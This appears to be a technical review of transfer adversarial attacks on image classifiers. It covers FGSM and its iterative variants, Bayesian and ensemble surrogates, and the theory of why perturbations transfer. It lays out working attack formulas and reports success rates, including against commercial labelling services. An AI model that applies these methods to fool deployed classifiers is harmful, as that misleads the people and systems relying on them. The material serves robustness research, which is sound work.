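# How the training of a surrogate model affects the transfer of adversarial examples, and the role of uncertainty

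## What is a transfer attack, and what does the attacker know?

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "ostrich". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of example pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. An attack is called white-box if the attacker can read the classifier's weights, and black-box if not. White-box attacks are easy because the attacker can use calculus to work out which way to change each pixel.

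A transfer attack is one way around that obstacle. The attacker uses full access to their own model, the surrogate, to craft adversarial examples, then feeds the same images to the classifier they want to fool, the target. This often works because networks that learned the same task tend to share some of their mistakes. The success rate depends on both models, particularly on how the attacker trained the surrogate.

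Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that such examples carried over from one network to another. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. The smallest distortions that fooled one network every time fooled the others in only 5 to 26% of cases. With larger distortions, the rates rose to 96–98% between two networks trained on the same half and 22–50% between networks trained on different halves, while random noise of that size caused errors in under 3% of cases. The examples therefore did not depend on a single training run. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that examples also transferred between quite different kinds of model, though at very uneven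 rates. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the altered digits, depending on the kind of model they came from, and a decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. They also used a surrogate to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. Training the surrogate took 800 queries to each target, whereas the attacker in most later work on transfer gets none.

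### How the attacker computes the perturbation

Write $x$ for the original picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1, $y$ for its true label, and $\delta$ for the change that the attacker adds. The surrogate is a function $f_s$ with weights $\theta_s$. Its loss $L$ is a number that stays small while the model gives the right label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. The attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the picture:

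$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_s(x+\delta;\,\theta_s),\, y\big)$$

This formula does not include the target, $f_t$. The attacker solves the problem on the surrogate and hopes that $f_t$ also gets $x+\delta$ wrong.

The constraint is a rough proxy for changes a person would not notice. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. Under the L2 norm, $\varepsilon$ limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot if the rest change little. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) used ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and allowed an L-infinity budget of 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step colour scale, or an L2 budget of 3. A 224-by-224 colour picture has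 150,528 values, so an L2 budget of 3, spread evenly, allows a change of about 2/255 to each.

Many papers allow a larger perturbation budget. Gubri's dissertation, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), lists twelve that allow 16/255 on ImageNet, which may well make the change visible. Success rates rise with the budget, so a rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

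Four methods for solving the maximisation recur throughout the literature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels. Such a function is largest when every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss, and the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives that direction:

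$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x;\theta_s), y)\big)$$

Their reasoning also explains why tiny changes are enough. In a linear model with $n$ weights of average size $m$, pushing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This movement grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and his co-authors thought that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to explain why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer.

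Real networks curve, though, and one long step may overshoot. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t;\theta_s), y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the picture back to within the budget and the valid pixel range whenever a step leaves them. Gubri and colleagues ran 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$. The momentum variant (MI-FGSM) keeps a fading total of past gradients, so that one odd gradient cannot throw the search off course:

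$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t;\theta_s), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t;\theta_s), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The factor $\mu$, often around 0.9, controls how slowly old gradients fade. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as I-FGSM but starts from a random point inside the budget, and usually repeats the search from several such points:

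$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}\big(\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}\big)$$

PGD is the usual choice for testing how robust a known model is. It may be less suited to transfer, since Gubri found that its examples transferred less well than those of plain I-FGSM.

The measure of success is the transfer success rate. Take $N$ pictures that the target labels correctly, alter each one on the surrogate, and count the share that the target now gets wrong:

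$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta_t) \neq y_i\big]$$

The attack starts from pictures that the target labels correctly, because otherwise the target's ordinary mistakes would count as successes for the attacker. Any wrong label counts as a success here. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label are a separate problem.

### What the attacker knows

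"Black-box" covers several different situations. Some black-box attackers query the target hundreds or thousands of times and use its outputs to guide their search, but the transfer attacker here gets no outputs from the target. This restriction is realistic when the target's owner limits access or when the attack takes place in the physical world. Gubri points out that someone who has to print each attempt, set it up on site and photograph it cannot practically make a thousand attempts.

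Apart from queries, an attacker may or may not know the target's architecture (the kinds and sizes of its layers and how they connect), its training data, and its weights. If the attacker knows all three, the attack is white-box. Gubri and colleagues mostly studied an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data but not the weights, which is strictly a grey-box setting. Knowing how a network was trained isn't enough to know its weights, because training is partly random. The weights start at random values, and each small update uses a randomly chosen batch of pictures, so two runs of the same script end with different weights.

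Intra-architecture transfer means fooling a target that has the same architecture as the surrogate. In inter-architecture transfer, the attacker does not know the target's architecture, and the surrogate's is different. Researchers usually simulate inter-architecture transfer by holding out one architecture. For instance, Gubri and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on four architectures and tested them on a fifth.

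Experimenters hide the training data much less often. Gubri and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on the same full training set, even when the architecture was supposed to be unknown. Their success rates therefore describe an attacker who has the target's training data. The digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that this could matter a lot, because success rates fell sharply between networks trained on different halves of the data, although those networks were tiny and the task was easy.

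### Why an example that fools one model may miss another

A model overfits when it fits the quirks of its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. An adversarial example can overfit to the surrogate in a similar way. The attack optimises the picture against the surrogate's weights, and some of the weaknesses it finds will be specific to those weights, so the picture may work less well on the target.

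Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) show the pattern in their benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They crafted examples on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture), with a budget of 16/255. They then tested them on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and on ViT, a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and works very differently.

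| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the surrogate but lowered it on both of the other models, which is consistent with overfitting to the surrogate. Adding momentum restored the transfer without lowering success on the surrogate, so taking many steps is not harmful in itself. However, some of the one-step attack's advantage may come from larger perturbations. A single FGSM step probably produces these because it uses the full budget on nearly every pixel, whereas small steps in opposite directions partly cancel. Gubri reports the opposite order from his own preliminary experiments, with I-FGSM ahead of FGSM.

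More data and added randomness can reduce ordinary overfitting, and both remedies have counterparts in transfer attacks. Test-time techniques change the attack but not the surrogate's training. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image at every step of the attack, so the perturbation cannot rely on exact pixel positions. The skip gradient method applies to networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers. It gives more weight to the gradient through these connections than to the gradient through the blocks. Ghost networks produce many slightly different surrogates from one trained model by randomly switching off units or altering the skip connections during the attack.

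The other group of remedies applies earlier, to the surrogate's training. The attacker can train several networks independently and attack them together, collect several versions of one network, or train a single network differently. Any of these can be combined with a test-time technique.

Training a surrogate takes much more computation than attacking with it. Gubri counts 166,551,710 forward and backward passes through the network to train one standard ImageNet model for 130 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training set). Attacking all 50,000 evaluation pictures takes between 250,000 and 2,500,000 passes, so training one surrogate takes roughly 67 to 670 times as many passes as using it. Training an ensemble of ten takes ten times as many passes as training one.

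### The vocabulary of uncertainty

An attacker who knows everything about the target except its weights is uncertain in a quite specific way, and Bayesian statistics has a language for it. The starting point is a prior, a probability distribution that says which weights are plausible before anyone has looked at the data. Standard training already implies one. Most networks train with weight decay, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and for $N$ training examples this has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero:

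$$p(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\Big(0,\; \tfrac{1}{N\lambda} I\Big)$$

The weight posterior is what becomes of the prior once the training data $D$ are in. It gives more probability to weights under which the observed labels would have been likely:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers draw samples from an approximation to it. Much of the Bayesian argument about transfer depends on whether the weights of a normally trained target resemble such a sample, which is an empirical question.

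The posterior predictive is the label distribution that results from averaging the predictions of all possible weights, each counted by its posterior probability. With $S$ sampled sets of weights it becomes a plain average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

Suppose this average gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each. That could mean that every plausible network is torn between the two, perhaps because the picture is blurred. Or half of the networks could be sure of "cat" and the other half sure of "dog". The blurred picture is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing itself and would remain even if the weights were known. The split between confident networks is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which weights are the right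 ones. A common way to separate them uses the entropy $H$, which is zero for a certain prediction and one bit for an even choice between two labels:

$$\text{aleatoric} = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big], \qquad \text{epistemic} = H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] - \text{aleatoric}$$

The blurred picture scores one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and none of epistemic, and the confident but divided networks score the reverse.

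The attacker's uncertainty about the target's weights is epistemic. Other gaps in the attacker's knowledge are harder to classify. Gubri and colleagues suggest that not knowing the training data would add aleatoric uncertainty, but this is odd if aleatoric uncertainty is the kind that more knowledge can't reduce, since the attacker could in principle find out what the data were. A target that randomly resizes each input image as a defence is a better example of aleatoric uncertainty, because the attacker can't predict the next random resize however much they learn. An attacker who doesn't know about the defence also has epistemic uncertainty.

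## Why would uncertainty about the target's weights matter?

An attacker who cannot read the target's weights can still ask which weights it is likely to have. Gubri and colleagues built an argument for Bayesian surrogates on this question. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The attacker knows the target's architecture.
2. The attacker knows its training set.
3. The attacker does not know its weights, which the owner fitted by maximum likelihood, meaning that training looked for the weights under which the observed labels are most probable.
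4. The attacker has a reasonable prior for those weights.
5. The attacker cannot query the target.

For the attacker, the target's weights $\theta_t$ are a random variable, even though they have been fixed since training ended. The random starting weights and the random order of the batches could have led to many different networks, and the attacker does not know which one they produced.

The next premise is that this random variable follows, at least roughly, the weight posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$. If it does, the attacker should choose the perturbation that works best on average over the posterior:

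$$\delta^* \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_t \sim p(\theta \mid D)} \; p(y \mid x+\delta,\, \theta_t)$$

The quantity on the right is the posterior predictive probability of the true label, computed on the altered picture. In practice, Gubri and colleagues replace it with an average over $S$ sampled sets of weights:

$$\delta_{\{\theta_s\}} \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x+\delta,\, \theta_s), \qquad \theta_s \sim p(\theta \mid D)$$

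An ordinary transfer attack uses a single trained network instead of averaging over the weights the target might have. In Bayesian terms, this is a plug-in estimate, because the attacker picks one plausible set of weights and treats them as the target's.

Using many networks need not make the attack slower. Gubri and colleagues shuffle the sampled networks and go through them in turn, using the gradient of just one at each step. A 50-step attack therefore takes the same amount of computation with fifteen networks as with one. Only FGSM, which takes a single step, has to compute the gradient of every network at once. Almost all the extra computation needed to average over networks goes into training them.

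### A toy case with two possible targets

Suppose the target is a linear classifier with two inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and it gives the right label as long as this sum, the margin, is positive. The attacker knows only that the target is equally likely to be target A, with weights (0.8, 0.6), or target B, with weights (0.8, −0.6). The unaltered picture has a margin of 0.5 under both, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1. Moving the picture in the direction opposite to the weights lowers the margin fastest.

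| Attack | Change to the picture | New margin, target A | New margin, target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A alone | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.5 | 0.22 |
| Against the mean weights (0.8, 0) | (−1, 0) | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Attacking A alone fools A by a wide margin but does not fool B. B's weight on the second input has the opposite sign, so the change to that input lowers A's margin but raises B's. These weights cancel in the mean, so an attack on the mean weights uses the whole perturbation budget on the input that affects both targets alike. It lowers each target's margin by less than the attack on A lowered A's, but by enough to fool both.

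The same comparison holds for probabilities. A common way to turn a margin $m$ into the probability of the right label is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The average probability over the two targets starts at 0.62. Attacking A alone lowers it to 0.47, and attacking the mean lowers it to 0.43.

All of this depends on how much the targets have in common. If the weights are instead (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), the attack on the mean lowers each margin by only 0.28, which fools neither target. An attack on A alone would still fool A, and so succeed half the time. Yet the attack on the mean is better under the Bayesian objective, because it gives the true label a lower average probability (0.55 against 0.59). Minimising that average is therefore a good proxy for fooling as many targets as possible only if the plausible targets share weaknesses that an attack can exploit within the budget.

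### From weight decay to a prior

Assumption 4 sounds demanding, but it asks for very little in practice, because weight decay already implies a prior. To see why, write $L_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. Training then minimises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\theta)$$

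Multiplying $J$ by $-N$ and taking the exponential gives

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) \;\times\; \exp\Big(-\frac{N\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big)$$

The product is the likelihood of the labels, and the other factor is, up to a constant, the bell-shaped prior with variance $1/(N\lambda)$. The weights that minimise $J$ therefore also have the highest posterior density, and an attacker who knows $\lambda$ knows the prior. For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten categories, has 50,000 training pictures, so a weight decay of 0.0001 gives each weight a prior variance of 0.2, or a standard deviation of about 0.45.

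Gubri and colleagues did not follow this strictly. Gubri lists a weight decay of 0.0001 for the CIFAR-10 targets but 0.0003 or 0.0005 for the Bayesian surrogates, so the surrogates had a narrower prior than the targets. He also tested whether a broader prior would make a better surrogate, and found that the weight decay that was best for transfer on CIFAR-10 was also best for ordinary accuracy.

The derivation also reveals a gap in the argument, which assumes that the trained weights are a random draw from the posterior. Training searches for a peak of the posterior, and with many weights a random draw is typically far from a peak. If the posterior were a simple bell curve over a million independent weights, nearly every random draw would lie about a thousand standard deviations from the peak. A perfect optimiser would always end on a peak, and the attacker would be unsure only which one.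 The premise therefore holds only if training misses the peak in a way that makes its result resemble a random draw.

### Does gradient descent sample the posterior?

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which computes each gradient on a random batch and so gets a noisy version of the gradient over the full training set. A related method, Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to every step. With noise of the right size and very small steps, the weights eventually visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The question is whether the batch noise in SGD can have the same effect.

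According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample a tempered posterior if its noise were equally strong in all directions and everywhere in weight space. A tempered posterior is the posterior raised to the power $1/T$ and rescaled, where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ it is the posterior itself, and at lower temperatures the probability is more concentrated around the weights with the lowest loss. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and the batch size together determine the temperature.

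Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied SGD with a constant learning rate, which first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it indefinitely. They assumed that the gradient noise is Gaussian with constant covariance near the optimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss around the optimum is quadratic. Under these assumptions, the distribution of the weights settles into a Gaussian centred on the optimum.

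The case of a single weight shows how this relates to the posterior. Let $k$ be the curvature of the bowl, $c$ the variance of the gradient from one example, $b$ the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate. Then

$$\text{variance under SGD} = \frac{\eta\, c}{2\,b\,k}, \qquad \text{variance of the posterior} = \frac{1}{N k}$$

The two are equal when $\eta = 2b/(Nc)$. At a higher learning rate the weight varies too widely, and at a lower one it stays too close to the optimum. With many weights, a single learning rate usually cannot match every direction, so the best choice uses the average noise. Directions with more noise than average then get too much spread, and those with less get too little. Rescaling the steps by the inverse of the full noise covariance would make the match exact, but Mandt and his co-authors call this impractical for large models. They illustrated the match on linear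 and logistic regression, which are far simpler than a deep network.

Typical image classifiers clearly don't meet these conditions, because their owners lower the learning rate during training. Gubri's CIFAR-10 targets trained for 300 epochs with Adam, a variant of SGD, and the learning rate dropped to a tenth every 75 epochs. By the formula above, each drop would eventually shrink the spread around an optimum to a tenth, so the posterior could match that spread at one stage at most. Gubri and colleagues deal with this by averaging over optima. Each run ends close to one optimum, and the endpoints of many runs form the posterior. But the analysis by Mandt and colleagues covers a single optimum, so the attacker can't use it to work out how often training ends at one optimum rather than another. Gubri and colleagues use an experiment for that.

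*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two distributions directly. It compared the functions that networks compute instead of their weights, since many sets of weights give the same function. In the main test, small fully connected networks learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each network trained on 10,000 pictures until it made no errors on them, then labelled 100 new pictures. Two networks counted as the same function if all 100 labels agreed, which allows about $10^{30}$ possible functions. The researchers repeated the training a million times to see how often each function came up. They estimated the posterior probability of the same functions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes Bayesian networks of infinite width.

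The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior, and each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The correlation also held for other optimisers, for small convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews. The average error was also similar, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

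This is good evidence that SGD roughly resembles sampling from the posterior, but it doesn't establish all that the attack relies on. The tasks had two labels, the networks were small, and the posterior was approximated. Mingard and colleagues also used a different prior, the distribution of the random starting weights, whereas Gubri and colleagues derive theirs from weight decay. The match was in the labels of 100 unaltered pictures, but an adversarial perturbation depends on how a network's output changes near a picture. Two networks could agree on all 100 labels while their gradients near those pictures differ. Mingard and colleagues also report smaller differences between SGD and the posterior that depend on settings such as the batch size. Gubri and colleagues list the premise as a threat to their study's validity and say that a definitive proof would strengthen it.

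No such proof has appeared since. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) reject the assumption that a neural network's optimum is bowl-shaped, because the loss hardly changes in many directions. They model late training as a fluid spreading through a porous material, where some regions are hard to enter. In their model, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior that gives extra weight to the regions it can easily reach. This would explain the correlation that Mingard and colleagues found, but SGD's distribution would still differ systematically from the true posterior.

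Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, go further and call the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Even Langevin dynamics, which samples from the posterior in principle, would need unrealistically long runs. SGD also has the wrong distribution within a single basin (a region from which training flows down to the same low loss). They think it is reasonable to make the weaker claim that training ends in each basin about as often as the basin's share of the prior would suggest. If so, an attacker's posterior samples would come from the right basins in about the right proportions, but with the wrong spread inside each basin.

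More recent theory still idealises the noise in SGD to derive the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) assumes small steps, small batches and noise that changes slowly with the weights, and derives a tempered posterior. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) uses Langevin dynamics and notes that the noise in ordinary SGD has more structure. The premise is a plausible approximation to which functions training finds, but it is doubtful as a description of the weights themselves.

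### Why a deep ensemble would be the ideal sampler

An attacker who knows the target's architecture, data and training procedure can run the training again. Each run starts from new random weights and takes its batches in a new random order, so it gives an independent draw from exactly the distribution that the target came from. A deep ensemble is a collection of such draws, so the attacker doesn't need that distribution to resemble the posterior.

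Gubri and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is optimal for intra-architecture transfer, given unlimited computing power. They add two conditions to the original five assumptions. The attacker must use the target's optimiser, and the attack must find the minimum of the averaged objective, which it may fail to do if the gradients vanish. Their experiments meet the optimiser condition more closely on CIFAR-10, where surrogates and targets were trained the same way, than on ImageNet, where both came ready-trained from different outside sources. "Optimal" here means giving the true label the lowest average probability, which, as the toy case shows, may not fool the most targets.

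The argument therefore has two separate parts. Averaging over the networks that training could have produced makes sense whenever training is random. Sampling from the posterior is a substitute for retraining that takes less computation, since methods such as cSGLD collect their samples in a single training run. A poor match between the posterior and the results of training would weaken the case for this substitute, but not the case for deep ensembles.

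### Averaging and ensembling

Gubri and colleagues also claim that Bayesian averaging suits this problem better than ensembling in general. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) illustrates the distinction they rely on with three overlapping circles on a plane. A point belongs to the class if it lies inside at least two of the circles, and each circle is one hypothesis about where the class lies. A vote among the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging starts with its weight spread over the circles, but as data accumulate, it shifts the weight to whichever circle fits best, even if the error rates differ by as little as 20% versus 19.99%, and its accuracy falls.

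The reason is that Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses produced all the data. Its weights represent uncertainty about which one, and more data remove that uncertainty. Minka calls this "soft model selection". An ensemble combines its members to do something that none of them could do alone, as the circles require. If the true model is among the candidates, the advantage reverses. Clarke, in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, reports that averaging then never does worse than stacking, which chooses the weights by cross-validation, as long as the noise is of a suitable size.

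Gubri and colleagues reason that the target is one particular network with a known architecture, so it must be among the candidates and averaging is the natural choice. This reasoning is flawed because the candidates in Minka's account are possible sources of the data, whereas the target did not produce the training labels but was fitted to them. The posterior describes which weights could have generated the labels, but the attacker wants to know which weights a training run ended with.

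The posterior over the target's weights can differ a great deal from the distribution that training produces. If two equally large basins differ in average loss by 0.0001 per picture, the difference in log-likelihood over 50,000 pictures is 5, which makes the better basin 148 times as probable under the posterior. Training might well end in either basin equally often, in which case an attacker who trusted the posterior would give almost no weight to half of the possible targets. The two distributions agree only if training behaves like a posterior sampler, so the argument about the true model cannot replace the evidence on SGD. Attacks based on either distribution give every network in the surrogate the same weight and differ only in where the networks come from.

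### When the architecture is unknown

The same reasoning extends to an attacker who doesn't know the architecture. The attacker draws up a set of candidates $\mathcal{A}$, gives each architecture $a$ a prior probability $p(a)$, and updates it with the training data:

$$p(a \mid D) \propto p(D \mid a)\, p(a), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \mid D)\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta^a \mid D)}\; p^a(y \mid x, \theta^a)$$

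The factor $p(D \mid a)$ is the model evidence, the probability that an architecture gives to the observed labels when its weights are drawn at random from the prior. If the attacker picks $S_A$ architectures according to $p(a)$ and takes $S$ samples of weights from each, the attack becomes

$$\delta_A \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{S_A S} \sum_{a} p(D \mid a) \sum_{s=1}^{S} p^a(y \mid x+\delta,\, \theta_s^a)$$

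Model evidence is hard to estimate, so Gubri and colleagues assume that it is about the same for every architecture, which turns the weighted sum into a plain average. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but defend it by saying that they chose widely used architectures that suit these datasets. The assumption looks less plausible on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Their VGG targets on CIFAR-10 classified about 84% of the test images correctly, while the other targets classified 92 to 93% correctly. Although accuracy isn't the same as evidence, a gap that large makes equal evidence unlikely.

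The simplification may still bring the formula closer to what an attacker needs. Evidence measures how well an architecture explains the labels, and it builds up over the training set, so even a small advantage per picture would put nearly all the weight on one architecture. But the target's owner may have chosen an architecture because it was fast, familiar or free to download. An attacker would do better to weight the candidates by how likely owners are to use them, which $p(a)$ alone expresses.

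The inter-architecture experiments also depart from the theory because Gubri and colleagues leave the target's architecture out of the surrogate, to keep the comparison with ordinary ensembles fair. The true model is then not among the candidates, and by their own reasoning, ensembling should have the advantage over Bayesian averaging in that case. A deep ensemble is also no longer ideal, since retraining the wrong architecture doesn't sample from the distribution that the target came from.

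## How much does an ensemble of independently trained models help?

Liu, Chen and colleagues introduced the first ensemble attack in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They used five ready-trained ImageNet networks rather than one architecture trained several times. The five convolutional networks were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They treated each network in turn as the target and attacked the other four together, hypothesising that a picture that fools several networks is more likely to fool one more. They tested 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, so each photograph counts for one percentage point of the transfer success rate.

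| Target | Worst single surrogate | Best single surrogate | The other four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 62% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 66% | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 79% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 95% | 95% |

The ensemble did at least as well as the best single surrogate on every target, and an attacker would not know beforehand which single surrogate is best. It also needed smaller perturbations. The experiment set no fixed budget, and the root mean square change per pixel value was about 17 steps on the 255-step colour scale for the ensemble and about 23 for the single surrogates. Both are large compared with perturbations under a budget of 4/255, where the root mean square change cannot exceed 4 steps.

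The ensemble helped targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, even more. With a single surrogate, another network gave the chosen label to at most 4% of the pictures, compared with 11 to 46% for the held-out network when there were four surrogates. The ensemble's perturbations were larger this time (about 30 against 23), but Liu and colleagues had already found that enlarging the single-surrogate perturbations did not help.

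They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the images crafted on VGG-16 and 76% of those crafted on an ensemble. Its labels were close to the target label for 2% of the VGG-16 images and 18% of the ensemble images. The researchers judged the labels by eye, and part of the rise from 57% to 76% may come from the ensemble's larger perturbations.

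### How an attack combines its members

The attacker has to turn several networks into one objective. Member $i$ first computes a list of raw scores for the labels, the logits $z_i$, and then converts them into probabilities $p_i$. With $k$ members and the usual loss, the attacker can raise any of these three quantities:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(z_i(x+\delta), y\big)}_{\text{average the losses}} \qquad \underbrace{L\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i(x+\delta),\, y\Big)}_{\text{average the logits}} \qquad \underbrace{-\log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{average the probabilities}}$$

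The 2016 attack averaged probabilities, and later work added the other two, as Wang and colleagues recount in their review. The three look interchangeable but direct the attack at different members. Suppose there are only two labels and three members, which currently give the true label a probability of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. The first member is still confidently right, the second is undecided and the third is thoroughly fooled. Differentiating each objective with respect to each member's margin gives that member's share of the total push:

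| What the attack averages | Member at 0.99 | Member at 0.50 | Member at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| Probabilities | 4% | 93% | 4% |
| Logits | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Of the three networks, one is already wrong, and averaging the losses puts two thirds of the gradient on it. Averaging the probabilities concentrates the gradient on the undecided network, and averaging the logits treats all three alike. This may be why *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used logit averaging for every attack it compared, on the grounds that this performed better. A weakness of logit averaging is that one member's logits can be so wrong that the average is wrong even though another member still labels the picture correctly.

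Gubri and colleagues use one member per step, which avoids averaging gradients within a step. I-FGSM under the L-infinity norm keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each member moves the picture by a full step however confident it is, unless its gradient is exactly zero. If the surrogate includes several architectures, though, they take one network from each and average those networks' gradients at each step.

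When the members' gradients are nearly perpendicular, a short step along their average raises each member's loss more slowly as the ensemble grows. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular to one another, although the boundaries of the regions that each network labelled correctly lined up well in the example they plotted. They suspected that the ensemble's gradient would also be nearly perpendicular to each member's, which would explain why one-step attacks on the ensemble did poorly. This overstates the problem for an ensemble of only four members. The average of $k$ perpendicular gradients of equal length has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each of them. For four members, the angle is 60 degrees, and a short step along the average raises each member's loss half as fast as a step along that member's own gradient. With 64 members, it would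 be an eighth as fast.

Several later methods therefore try to reconcile the members' gradients. The review by Wang and colleagues lists SVRE, which corrects the average gradient for the variance between members, and SMER, which uses reinforcement learning to set each member's weight.

### Looking for weaknesses that all members share

Chen and colleagues went further and worked out what a shared weakness should look like. Write $\ell_i$ for the loss with its sign reversed, so that a low value means that the attack on network $i$ is working, and $x$ for the altered picture. Let $q_i$ be the nearest point at which the attack on network $i$ works best. Close to that point,

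$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i(q_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-q_i)^\top H_i\,(x-q_i)$$

where the matrix $H_i$ of second derivatives describes how sharply the loss curves. No single picture can sit at every network's best point at once, and the second term is the price of missing them. If curvature and distance are uncorrelated, its average over the possible targets obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-q_i)^\top H_i\,(x-q_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-q_i\|_2^2\big]$$

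The first factor is small where the loss is flat with respect to the picture, and the second is small where the networks' optima lie close together. Chen and colleagues call a point with both properties a common weakness, and their common weakness attack uses a separate method to find each property. To find flat regions, it first takes a step that weakens the attack and continues from there, which penalises places where a small movement would undo the attack. To find points near every network's optimum, it takes a small step on each network in turn, starting from where the previous step ended, and then moves the picture along the total displacement. This favours directions on which the networks' gradients agree.

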